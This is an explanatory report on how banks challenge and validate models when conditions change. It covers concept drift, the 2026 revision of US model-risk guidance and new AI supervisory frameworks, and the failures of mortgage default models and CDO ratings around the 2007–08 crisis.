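# Effective challenge of deployed AI models when conditions change: lessons from bank model failures

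## What is effective challenge, and how can a model's assumptions expire?

Effective challenge is bank supervisors' term for critical review of a model by people with the expertise to judge it, the independence to be objective about it and the standing to get it changed. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and at what price, to value securities that seldom trade, and to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. A bad model can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone finds out, so supervisors have long expected banks to have a second group of experts check the first group's work.

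*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 by three US bank regulators (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC; the Federal Reserve; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC), defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The definition covers a machine-learning system that scores loan applicants, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The regulators excluded generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that take actions), and the OCC (2026) has since written a separate framework for examiners who encounter these systems in banks.

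Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Wrong use is often somebody's mistake, but it can also come about without anyone doing anything. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the older and fuller text that the regulators withdrew in 2026, includes the case of a bank that ends up using a model outside the conditions its developers had in mind because markets or customers have changed.

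Validation means reviewing a model before and during use to determine whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. It is the main form of challenge, but a bank can do plenty of validation with very little challenge if the reviewers' tests and reports never lead to changes in the model or its use.

### What a reviewer needs

A scorecard is the formula a lender uses to turn facts about an applicant, such as income, job and past repayments, into a probability of default. A bank might fit its scorecard to loans from years of low unemployment.

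- A reviewer without expertise checks that the code runs and the sums are right, and never asks which years the data came from.
- A reviewer without independence asks, sees the problem, and lets it pass because her bonus depends on the loans the scorecard will approve.
- A reviewer without standing writes the problem up in full, and the lending business thanks her for the report and carries on.

The borrowers get the same loans in all three cases, but the written record differs. A reviewer who lacks expertise leaves a clean report, while one who lacks standing leaves a written warning that an inquiry may find years later.

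Expert reviewers are harder to hire than it might seem. Greg Kirczenow, who leads AI model risk management at the Royal Bank of Canada, told RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, that in his experience machine learning has a steep learning curve, although people assume anyone with a statistics degree can pick it up quickly. He looks for reviewers on the same level as the developers, because less expert reviewers cannot challenge them. He also says that even developers acting in good faith need reviewers, because people find it very difficult to see their own biases.

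The Federal Reserve and OCC let a model's developers and users do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own. They wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, with separate reporting lines as a support. Their test of standing, which an outsider could apply, is whether the bank can point to a pattern of actual cases in which validation led it to change a model or the way it used one.

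### Who does what in a bank

The lending business owns the scorecard and is responsible for how it performs and how staff use it. It also has to tell the reviewers about anything new or changed. The developers choose the data and the method, test the result and document it. The reviewers validate the scorecard before its first use and at intervals afterwards. Under the Federal Reserve and OCC framework, risk-control staff manage that review and have the authority to restrict a model's use. They can also grant temporary exceptions, which let a business keep using a model that has not passed.

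Internal audit assesses whether the review process works by checking whether validations happen on time and whether reviewers have the right incentives to find and report faults. It does not validate the scorecard again. The board of directors is responsible for the whole arrangement and decides how much model risk the bank will tolerate. In practice, it delegates day-to-day management to senior managers, who are supposed to make sure that challenge happens and that somebody fixes the problems it uncovers.

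The supervisor is outside the bank, and its examiners judge how well the bank manages its risks. Their leverage over models is limited. Under the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its partners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The people who use a model every day sometimes challenge it too. A loan officer who watches good customers get refused will complain. But the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to question a result that gives them an advantage. A scorecard that understates risk approves more loans, so a lending team with a volume target has little reason to report the error, even though it is the kind that costs the bank most.

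### How the data can move

Here x is what the bank knows about an applicant, and y is whether that person defaults. P(x) is the mix of applicants, and P(y given x) is the chance that a particular kind of applicant will default. A scorecard estimates P(y given x) from past loans. The bank's overall default rate depends on both P(x) and P(y given x), because it is the average chance of default across all kinds of applicants, weighted by each kind's share of the loans.

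Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants come in two kinds, safer and riskier, and that the bank lends to all of them.

| | Safer applicants: share, default rate | Riskier applicants: share, default rate | Defaults the scorecard forecasts, per 1,000 loans | Actual defaults, per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of low unemployment | 80%, 2% | 20%, 8% | 32 | 32 |
| New mix of applicants | 50%, 2% | 50%, 8% | 50 | 50 |
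| Same applicants, defaulting more | 80%, 3.5% | 20%, 11% | 32 | 50 |

The middle row shows covariate shift, which could happen if a rival lender closed and its riskier customers came to the bank. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definition, in which P(x) differs between two periods while P(y given x) stays the same. Although defaults rise by more than half, the scorecard forecasts the rise, so the bank can charge for it or lend less. But if the bank had only a handful of riskier applicants to learn from, its 8% estimate may have been poor from the start, and the new mix of applicants will make that error expensive.

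The bottom row shows concept drift, a change in P(y given x). The town's main employer has begun laying people off, but the applications show the same incomes and repayment histories as before, so a reviewer who studied only the applications would find nothing. Yet the bank is pricing its loans for 32 defaults and getting 50. The harmless case also produces 50 defaults, so the reviewer can tell the two cases apart only by comparing the total with the forecast.

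Researchers use the term "concept drift" inconsistently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses it for any change in the distribution of the data. The paper calls a change in P(y given x) "real drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift". Real drift is the useful sense for a reviewer, because it is the case in which the formula itself has gone wrong.

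A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relationships learned from past data no longer hold. The shift is the event itself, here the factory closing, and concept drift is the resulting change in the bank's records. Not every drift is a regime shift. Hinder and colleagues distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones, and both from changes that recur, such as seasonal ones. It can be hard to tell which kind a change is while it is still under way.

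Real cases usually mix the two kinds of movement, and one can hide the other. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, fitted one model to mortgages from the second quarter of 2006 and another to mortgages from the second quarter of 2010, using data from Fannie Mae, the US mortgage finance company. Between the two dates, the overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, which they attribute mostly to much stricter lending. Among borrowers with a credit score below 706, it fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. But when Lesnik and Schäfer gave the 2006 model the details of the 2010 borrowers in that group, it forecast a default rate of only 2.4%. Lenders had picked better applicants from within the group, but those applicants defaulted about 15% more often than similar borrowers would have on the 2006 pattern. The falling default rates hid this increase, which is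 modest and comes from a single pair of quarters.

### Four ways an assumption expires

An assumption can expire because the environment changes, people respond to the model, the bank uses the model for a new purpose, or an input or a vendor's component changes.

A change in the environment is the familiar reason a model's assumptions expire. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) gives the example of a recession, in which rising unemployment leads to more defaults and also changes how employment or income relates to risk. Having a job, for instance, is weaker evidence that a borrower will repay if the employer is about to close.

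People's responses to a model are harder to deal with, because the model itself causes the change. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports nine months of fieldwork on credit scoring in Nairobi, where lenders have used mobile-money and airtime records to assess creditworthiness. Borrowers there have learned to change SIM cards, which serve as a form of identity, and to pay off one digital loan by taking another elsewhere. The paper links these practices to default rates that have reached 40%, though lenders in the same market are also accused of charging more than 100% a year, which must account for some of the defaults. Similarly, if borrowers discover that a busy account earns a higher credit limit, some will pass money back and forth with a friend, and the number of transactions will no longer be much evidence of creditworthiness.

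A new use can make a model unreliable even if outside conditions haven't changed. Suppose the bank built its scorecard to accept or refuse applicants. For that purpose, the scorecard only has to rank them correctly around a cut-off. If the bank then uses it to set interest rates, the predicted probabilities must also be accurate, and perhaps nobody has ever checked them closely. The Federal Reserve and its partners treat any such extension as a source of extra risk that calls for fresh analysis. But somebody first has to recognise it as an extension, and the team making the change may see it as a sensible saving.

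Changes to inputs are perhaps the easiest of the four to miss. For example, a credit bureau might change how it counts missed payments, or a software update might replace monthly income with annual income. The borrowers' prospects are the same, but x no longer means what it did when the developers fitted the formula, so P(y given x) has changed. With a vendor model (one that an outside company supplies), the bank may not be able to see the code, data or method, and so may have to infer the change from its effects.

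### Why nothing visibly breaks

A scorecard whose assumptions have expired still returns a plausible probability for every applicant. The assumption about unemployment was a fact about the years the data came from and is not written in the code, so the program cannot raise an error when that assumption stops being true.

The evidence also comes late, because borrowers default only after they have taken a loan and fallen behind on it. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) simulates a deployment in which the outcomes the lender would need to recalibrate its model arrive two years after the model goes live. Until then, the bank lends on the old formula and adds loans at the wrong price every month.

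Some of the usual measures change little even after the outcomes arrive. Lenders often grade a scorecard by how well it ranks people, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns against treating a stable ranking as proof of safety, since a model can keep applicants in nearly the same order while the true default probabilities change. In the invented example, defaults rise by 56% between the top and bottom rows of the table, while AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.63.

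A good result at launch does not offer much protection either. Developers commonly test a model on holdout data, which are records they did not use to fit it. Kirczenow pointed out to RBC Borealis that this shows only that the model works on similar data. If all the records come from good years, the holdout data do too. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted that risk estimates can become too optimistic in calm conditions, and that users may take favourable results as a sign that model risk is low.

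Any deployed model therefore raises two independent questions: whether a reviewer can tell from the evidence available at the time that an assumption has expired, and whether anyone will act if the reviewer notices.

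## What have bank supervisors asked for, and what do they ask for now?

US supervisors have issued three main texts on reviewing models since 2000, each replacing the one before. The OCC issued *Model Validation* (2000) because it had seen several banks make decisions based on wrong prices or exposure estimates, with serious consequences. It had also seen many more cases in which only luck prevented a large loss.

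Before a bank used a model, the OCC wanted an independent unit or outside reviewer to document its tests and its reasons for judging the model valid. Internal audit was to make sure that no model skipped this review. If a small bank had nobody independent to do the review, senior managers had to approve the models used for pricing and risk limits. The OCC also expected banks to notice when an assumption was out of date. For instance, mortgage models include a forecast of how many borrowers will repay early when interest rates move. The OCC wanted banks to compare that forecast with actual repayments every month. If repayments moved more than forecast for several months in a row, the forecast was biased.

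The OCC wrote that relying on unvalidated models to manage risk was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". The phrase comes from US banking law, under which an unsafe or unsound practice is grounds for formal enforcement action.

In April 2011 the OCC (2011) replaced the bulletin with guidance written jointly with the Federal Reserve, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance covered the whole life of a model and made effective challenge a guiding principle. Under the guidance, challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has good incentives if she works apart from the developers, her pay depends on the quality of her reviews, and the bank's culture encourages people to question decisions. She has influence if the bank gives her explicit authority, her unit has enough stature that people listen, and senior managers back her.

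Supervisors' current definition of effective challenge replaces incentives with independence. The two overlap, but "incentives" more plainly covered the case of a reviewer who sits in a separate department and reports to a different boss but still loses her bonus when a product launch slips.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the model-risk booklet in the examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, so OCC examiners lost their detailed manual along with the general guidance. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, Randall Guynn, attributed the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies expect the new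 guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 had applied to banks of every size, although small ones could do less.

| | 2000 | 2011 (SR 11-7) | 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who validates | People as independent as possible from the builders | People who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict | People with "sufficient independence"; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
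| How often | Continual comparison with results; independent review of changes | A review at least once a year; full validation at a fixed interval as good practice | No set interval; timing depends on the model, the data and "other practical constraints" |
| Use before validation is finished | None without formal approval | Possible where data are lacking, or by temporary exception, with other controls | Possible in cases such as "an urgent business need", with attention to limits and monitoring |
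| Vendor models | Same principles as in-house models; the vendor explains how it built and validated the model | The vendor supplies evidence, test results and known limits; the bank keeps a contingency plan | The bank works to understand the model and monitors its results; no list of what the vendor must supply |
| Force | Unvalidated models "potentially" unsafe and unsound | All banks should confirm that their practices conform | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

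SR 26-2 keeps the definition of effective challenge almost unchanged, but most of what the agencies removed had given reviewers standing within the bank. The guidance no longer calls for reviewers to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, or for risk-control staff to have the power to restrict a model's use. It also drops the duties of the board and senior managers, including prompt action on faults. A bank can keep all of these provisions, and a large one probably will for a while, since its internal policies already contain them.

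In SR 11-7 (2011), the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote that adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" when a model's results keep falling outside the limits the bank itself has set. In SR 26-2 (2026), the Federal Reserve and its partners kept the list but changed the verb to "may be warranted". SR 11-7 came close to turning every bank's error limits into triggers, which are thresholds set in advance whose crossing requires a stated action. Under SR 26-2, a bank can cross its own limit, consider the result and continue without changing the model. SR 26-2 also leaves the choice of remedy to the bank's own policy. The remedies include an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output that is usually quicker than rebuilding the model.

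The 2026 guidance keeps more of the advice on noticing trouble. It still advises banks to compare model outputs with outcomes, and to watch for changes in products, clients and market conditions that could undermine a model. But it drops a useful item from the inventory, the central list of a bank's models. SR 11-7 advised banks to record there how long they expected each model to remain valid, which would have required somebody to consider in advance what might make it invalid. The 2026 guidance advises recording only enough information to understand the model's risks.

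The "urgent business need" clause in the 2026 guidance also deserves some suspicion. Risk-control staff could already grant temporary exceptions under SR 11-7, but those were supposed to come with other safeguards, such as a timeline for finishing the validation. In 2011 the agencies' example of a good reason for using a model before validation was finished was a lack of data, which a reviewer can check. Urgency is mostly the business's own judgement, and the business will tend to see the most urgency when a model is about to make money. The 2026 guidance calls for telling the people affected about the model's limitations and for deciding on controls, but it sets no deadline and does not name who decides that the need is urgent.

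Supervisors' expectations for vendor models have shifted from the seller to the buyer. In 2000 the OCC criticized the idea that a model that has "met the market test" needs no checking, and reported that banks with good procedures often found material processing errors in the models they bought. SR 11-7 went further and told banks to require evidence from the vendor. The agencies' 2026 guidance instead asks banks to monitor a vendor model's results, however little the vendor discloses. A procurement officer who wants test results from a reluctant vendor can therefore no longer cite the SR 11-7 instruction.

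The statement that non-compliance will bring no criticism is less radical than it sounds, because guidance already lacked the force of law under rules the agencies adopted in 2021. A footnote to the statement cites those rules and preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The softer tone still matters to compliance departments, however. SR 11-7 uses the word "should" throughout, while SR 26-2 uses it once, in a footnote about generative and agentic AI, which the guidance does not cover.

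### Which AI systems are covered

That footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance but keeps other AI models in scope. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that drafts a loan officer's memo or an agent that chases missing documents. The agencies say they excluded these types because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's existing risk management should guide the controls it puts on anything the guidance doesn't cover.

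Real systems will include models on both sides of this line. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read payslips and pass an income figure to its scorecard. The scorecard is in scope, but the language model is not. A reviewer could still examine the language model indirectly, because SR 26-2 counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. But she would be checking only the income figures, and the guidance would not require the bank to tell her when the vendor had replaced the language model.

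In April the OCC wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They had not issued it by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm, which sells cybersecurity services to banks. A request for information only invites public comment, so binding rules would be much further off. In mid-September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside the federal guidance on models.

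### What examiners carry with them

By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

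The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, put some of those questions in writing. Following Executive Order 14434, the OCC uses "superintelligence" for everything that US law used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary fraud detectors, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Writers on AI safety generally use the word for a system that far exceeds human ability. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already deals with the rest. It disclosed that it had prepared the document with the help of AI.

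The framework has sixteen components, which run from permitted use to internal audit. Its central idea is that controls could grow stricter with the harm a system might do, however simple the system is. The OCC gives the example of a basic rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes simple rule-based software and treats complexity as a source of risk. The November approach seems better for deployed AI, because a simple program with access to the payments system can do damage that a more sophisticated one without access cannot.

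Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, describes what an examiner might look for. Before deployment, a bank may write down a system's purpose, what it may access and what circumstances could call for human review or suspension. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with the frequency and independence of the work adapted to how fast the system changes and how far the bank relies on a vendor's continuous updates. Adapting the frequency makes sense, since a bank would learn little from an annual review of a model that its vendor changes every month. Adapting the independence could mean more independent validation, as the OCC suggests where the consequences are high, but a bank in a hurry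 could also cite the pace of change as a reason to let the developers check their own work.

The OCC deliberately worded almost every statement in the framework with "may" or "could". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. A sensible bank will still read it, because it shows what examiners have in mind.

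State regulators had published something similar seven weeks earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state agencies' umbrella group, had set out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The CSBS has also recruited academics, industry figures and people from nonprofits to an AI advisory group. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, measured by number rather than assets. Most of those banks fall well below the $30 billion mark, so the playbook may reach many that the federal guidance was not aimed at. The playbook also covers generative AI.

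### Can a supervisor act before the losses arrive?

On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule that narrowed how examiners can respond to a weakness at a bank. The rule defines "unsafe or unsound practice", the basis for enforcement action, and restricts the use of a lesser tool, the matter requiring attention, which is a formal notice that a bank must fix something. The OCC (2026) told its examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

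Except for actual violations of banking law, an examiner may now issue a formal notice only if the bank's conduct is contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and also meets a test of financial harm. The conduct meets that test if it has already materially harmed the bank's finances. It also does so if, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, continuing it could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss.

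So an examiner may act before a loss, and the reference to foreseeable conditions gives her reason to consider a change in the economy. Showing that the harm would be material is harder. In the invented town, the main employer has begun laying people off, and the scorecard forecasts 32 defaults per 1,000 loans when the true figure is 50. If the loans are of equal size and the bank recovers half of each bad one, the unforecast losses equal 0.9% of the portfolio. At a bank where these loans make up half of all assets and capital equals 10% of assets, that is 4.5% of capital, and the examiner could argue that the harm is material. If the loans make up only 2% of assets, the same error costs less than 0.2% of capital, and she probably could not make that argument.

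Both calculations also assume that she knows about the extra defaults. Early on, while the scorecard could still be fixed cheaply, she has only an overdue validation, a data set from better years and some news about layoffs. The overdue validation looks like a process concern. To show that it poses a financial risk, she has to forecast the losses herself, which is roughly the work the bank failed to do.

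An examiner who cannot meet the test may make a "supervisory observation" instead. The bank does not have to show the observation to its board or act on it, and the OCC does not let examiners ask for a plan or track whether the bank responds. This puts the examiner in much the same position as an internal reviewer without standing.

The other half of the test may also be hard to meet. An examiner who wanted to show that a bank ignored generally accepted standards of prudent validation could once have cited SR 11-7, but its replacement states that it is not a standard. She could still cite the practices of careful banks, provided those banks maintain them.

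The OCC can be tougher with a large bank, and it reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time. But it generally gives a bank the chance to fix a problem before escalating. That approach is better suited to a weakness that grows slowly than to a model that approves loans every day.

### Other countries

Supervisors elsewhere have set different scopes for their rules. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to set regulatory capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it could cover systems that produce text. The statement also makes a named senior manager accountable for model risk. Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks,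 and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

The EU has gone furthest towards law. Its AI Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings legal duties on data quality, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. That same month, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines on AI risk for consultation, covering generative AI and AI agents. The draft is evidence that a supervisor can write guidance on generative AI while the technology is still changing. It is too soon to know whether such guidance improves models.

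### Was the loosening justified?

The agencies publicly argue that guidance should fit each bank and be less burdensome. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and to base examinations on risk. A practice that is right for one bank may be pointless at another, and reviewers who spend time updating files on harmless models have less time for dangerous ones.

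There is some evidence that banks or examiners had come to treat SR 11-7 as a checklist. The guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, though the review could simply affirm earlier work. Yet in 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them "to perform annual model validation", probably because some banks or examiners had been reading it that way.

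One reply is that the 2025 clarification dealt with this misreading, and that SR 11-7 already told banks to match their effort to the size of the risk. The OCC had also acknowledged in 2000 that validation could be expensive, particularly for smaller banks, but still warned against going without it. The agencies seem to have the stronger argument on community banks. It is harder to see why a bank with more than $30 billion in assets needed relief from looking at each of its models once a year, or from stating how long it expected them to last.

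The agencies' main argument on AI is speed. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a column in American Banker, acknowledges that it is hard to adapt faster than anyone can write rules, but argues that banks must manage the risk regardless. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). That is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but it does not explain why high-risk uses should have no guidance either.

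Critics say that the agencies removed the old expectations for these systems without replacing them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a Gallagher Re and MIT report that found US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth must have started from a very small base, and the figure doesn't show whether validation would have prevented any of the suits. State attorneys general have taken the argument to Congress. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

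One answer to the critics is that the gap is smaller than it looks. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes two resources that the Treasury issued in February, an AI lexicon and a risk framework for financial firms, with four more planned. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argued in September that examiners already have usable tools (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). Since November, examiners at national banks have had an OCC framework to work from.

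These documents do not give reviewers the standing to overcome an unwilling manager. A reviewer who wants her bank to stop using a language model can borrow good questions from the Treasury or the OCC, but the strongest text she can cite is a footnote. The August rule also weakens the threat that an examiner will take her side. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the recent limits on supervisory criticism because of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That request addresses the problem more directly than the complaint about missing guidance does. Still, firm wording was never enough by itself. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on its "London Whale" trades in 2012, the year after SR 11-7 came out.

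## How did bank models fail when the world changed around them?

In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–08, American mortgage lenders, credit rating agencies and bank trading desks relied on models fitted to data from fairly calm times. Lenders used their models to forecast how many borrowers would default, rating agencies to grade the bonds that banks built out of those mortgages, and trading desks to estimate how much a bank could lose in a day. All three failed within about a year of one another, and the trading models failed again in March 2020. The causes differed, so a reviewer would have needed different evidence to catch each failure.

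### Default models after lenders began selling their loans

A lender considering a subprime mortgage (a home loan to somebody with a weak credit record) can use hard and soft information. Hard information is anything the lender can document, such as a credit score. Soft information is what a loan officer notices but an outsider cannot verify, such as signs that the applicant's employer is in trouble or that the appraiser overvalued the house. Models that predict default use only hard information.

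Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that these models broke down because lenders stopped collecting soft information, such as what a loan officer learns by interviewing an applicant. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997, pooling them and selling them to investors, and almost 85% by 2006. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it may well pay for an interview. Investors can't check what the officer learned and won't pay extra for it, so a lender that expects to sell the loan has little reason to interview the applicant. It therefore approves some borrowers whom an interview would have weeded out.

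To test this, they fitted a default model to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders were selling about 35% of them. The model used each borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house), the interest rate and a few other recorded facts. They then used the unchanged formula to forecast what share of each year's loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. The forecast was too low every year, and the error grew. The model forecast that about 6% of the 2004 loans would default, but 13.9% did. For loans from 2006, the forecast was too low by 25.5 percentage points.

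The change in what a credit score represented is an example of concept drift. In 1998, a loan officer had often also assessed the borrower behind a given score, but by 2006 often nobody had.

Several of the paper's other results support this explanation. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for about 3% of the variation in interest rates, so lenders must have set rates largely on other grounds. By 2006, the scores and ratios accounted for almost 50%. The default model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, for whom an interview would have been most useful. When Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to loans from the late 1990s and used it to forecast defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before lenders' behaviour had changed much, the average error was close to zero.

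Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation, and they clearly explain a good deal, but the model would have failed even with a perfect forecast of prices. Rajan and colleagues refitted it each year on all the earlier loans and gave it the actual path of house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster had at the time. For loans from 2006, this cut the shortfall from 15.1 percentage points to 6.1. One weakness of the study is that it has no figures on how much each lender sold, so it has to compare periods, and many other things changed between 1997 and 2006.

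Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an example of the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of economic relationships estimated under one policy to predict the effects of another. People base their decisions on the rules they face, so the relationships change when the rules do. For example, if workers come to expect inflation, they build it into their wage demands, and a government can no longer reduce unemployment by raising inflation. In the mortgage market, the new rule was that lenders could pass the risk of default to somebody else.

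In a passage that Wikipedia quotes, Lucas wrote that his argument was fundamental for judging policies but had only occasional significance for short-term forecasts. A default model is a forecasting tool, but a reviewer in 2003 could safely have relied on that distinction only if the rules stayed the same, and lenders were selling a larger share of their loans every year.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation fully explains the failures. They used records of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, which include the years after 2008 when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to forecast defaults in every other year. A model fitted to 2006 loans forecast 37% too few defaults among the home-purchase loans of 2007. Even when given the actual paths of house prices, mortgage rates and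 unemployment, it forecast 12% too few. Models kept failing after the crisis, though often by forecasting too many defaults. One fitted to 2009 loans, also given the actual paths, forecast 42% too many defaults among the purchase loans of 2015.

Kiefer and Mayock trace the instability to changes in how borrowers' circumstances and expectations relate to what later happens to them. Among loans from 2007, a borrower with no down payment was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than one who had borrowed less than 60% of the house's value. Among purchase loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. A missing down payment matters much more when house prices are falling than when they are rising. This finding is compatible with Rajan and colleagues' explanation, and together they suggest that default models go wrong whenever conditions change a lot, and that the loss of soft information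 made the error of the 2000s larger and more dangerous.

A reviewer could have seen some of this coming without waiting two years for defaults. As soon as lenders made the loans, it was possible to see that interest rates depended increasingly on credit scores and that more borrowers were not fully documenting their income and assets. The share of such borrowers rose from about 25% in 1997 to about 45% in 2006. The defaults were more ambiguous because the first forecasts to fail were for loans from 2001, a recession year, and a reviewer could reasonably have blamed the recession. The rating agency S&P adjusted its model in November 2007, raising forecast defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

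### CDO ratings and the assumption that bonds fail separately

When banks turned a pool of mortgages into bonds, they divided the pool into layers called tranches. Junior tranches lose money first and senior ones last, so a senior tranche can earn the top rating, AAA, even if the mortgages are poor. Tranches with a middling rating such as BBB were hard to sell, so bankers used collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bought BBB tranches from many pools and divided them into tranches again. Rating agencies gave most of the new bonds a AAA rating, arguing that if one BBB bond went bad, the others probably would not.

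*Find the Mistake* (Waldmann, 2010) discusses a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. Suppose that a tranche pays in full unless ten or more of them default. If defaults are independent, the tranche has a 2.8% chance of failing.

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that one year in ten is bad for everybody. The chance of default is 23% in the bad year and 3% in each of the other nine, so the average is still 5%.

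| The tranche fails if | Independent defaults | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more of the 100 mortgages default | 2.8% | 10% |
| 20 or more of the 100 mortgages default | about 1 in 10 million | 8% |

The more senior tranche goes from extremely safe to riskier than most junk bonds, although the expected number of defaults is the same in both columns. The correlation between any two mortgages' defaults in the last column is less than 0.08, which most people would call negligible. It is also hard to detect, because there is about a one in eight chance of going twenty years without a bad year, and somebody who studied only those twenty years would conclude that mortgages default independently, 3% of the time. Coval, Jurek and Stafford concluded that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of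 default risk and correlation.

The rating agencies had little basis for their confidence. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, describes how Moody's estimated the correlations between securities. Gary Witt, a former manager there, told the commission that the firm had no good model and so "made them up" by asking its analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. Moody's later used data, but from a period when house prices were rising and very few borrowers missed payments. It ended up assuming that two mortgage securities were less closely correlated than two securities backed by credit cards or car loans.

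The assumption of low correlation had once been more reasonable. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, identified 727 CDOs from 1999 to 2007. In the first two years, mortgage-related securities made up only 21% of the total, and the rest included aircraft leases and mobile-home loans. Some of these other assets did badly in the 2001 recession, and the industry blamed too much variety. By 2006 the typical CDO held mostly subprime mortgage bonds and pieces of other CDOs. CDOs kept the same ratings even though they no longer had the variety that had justified those ratings.

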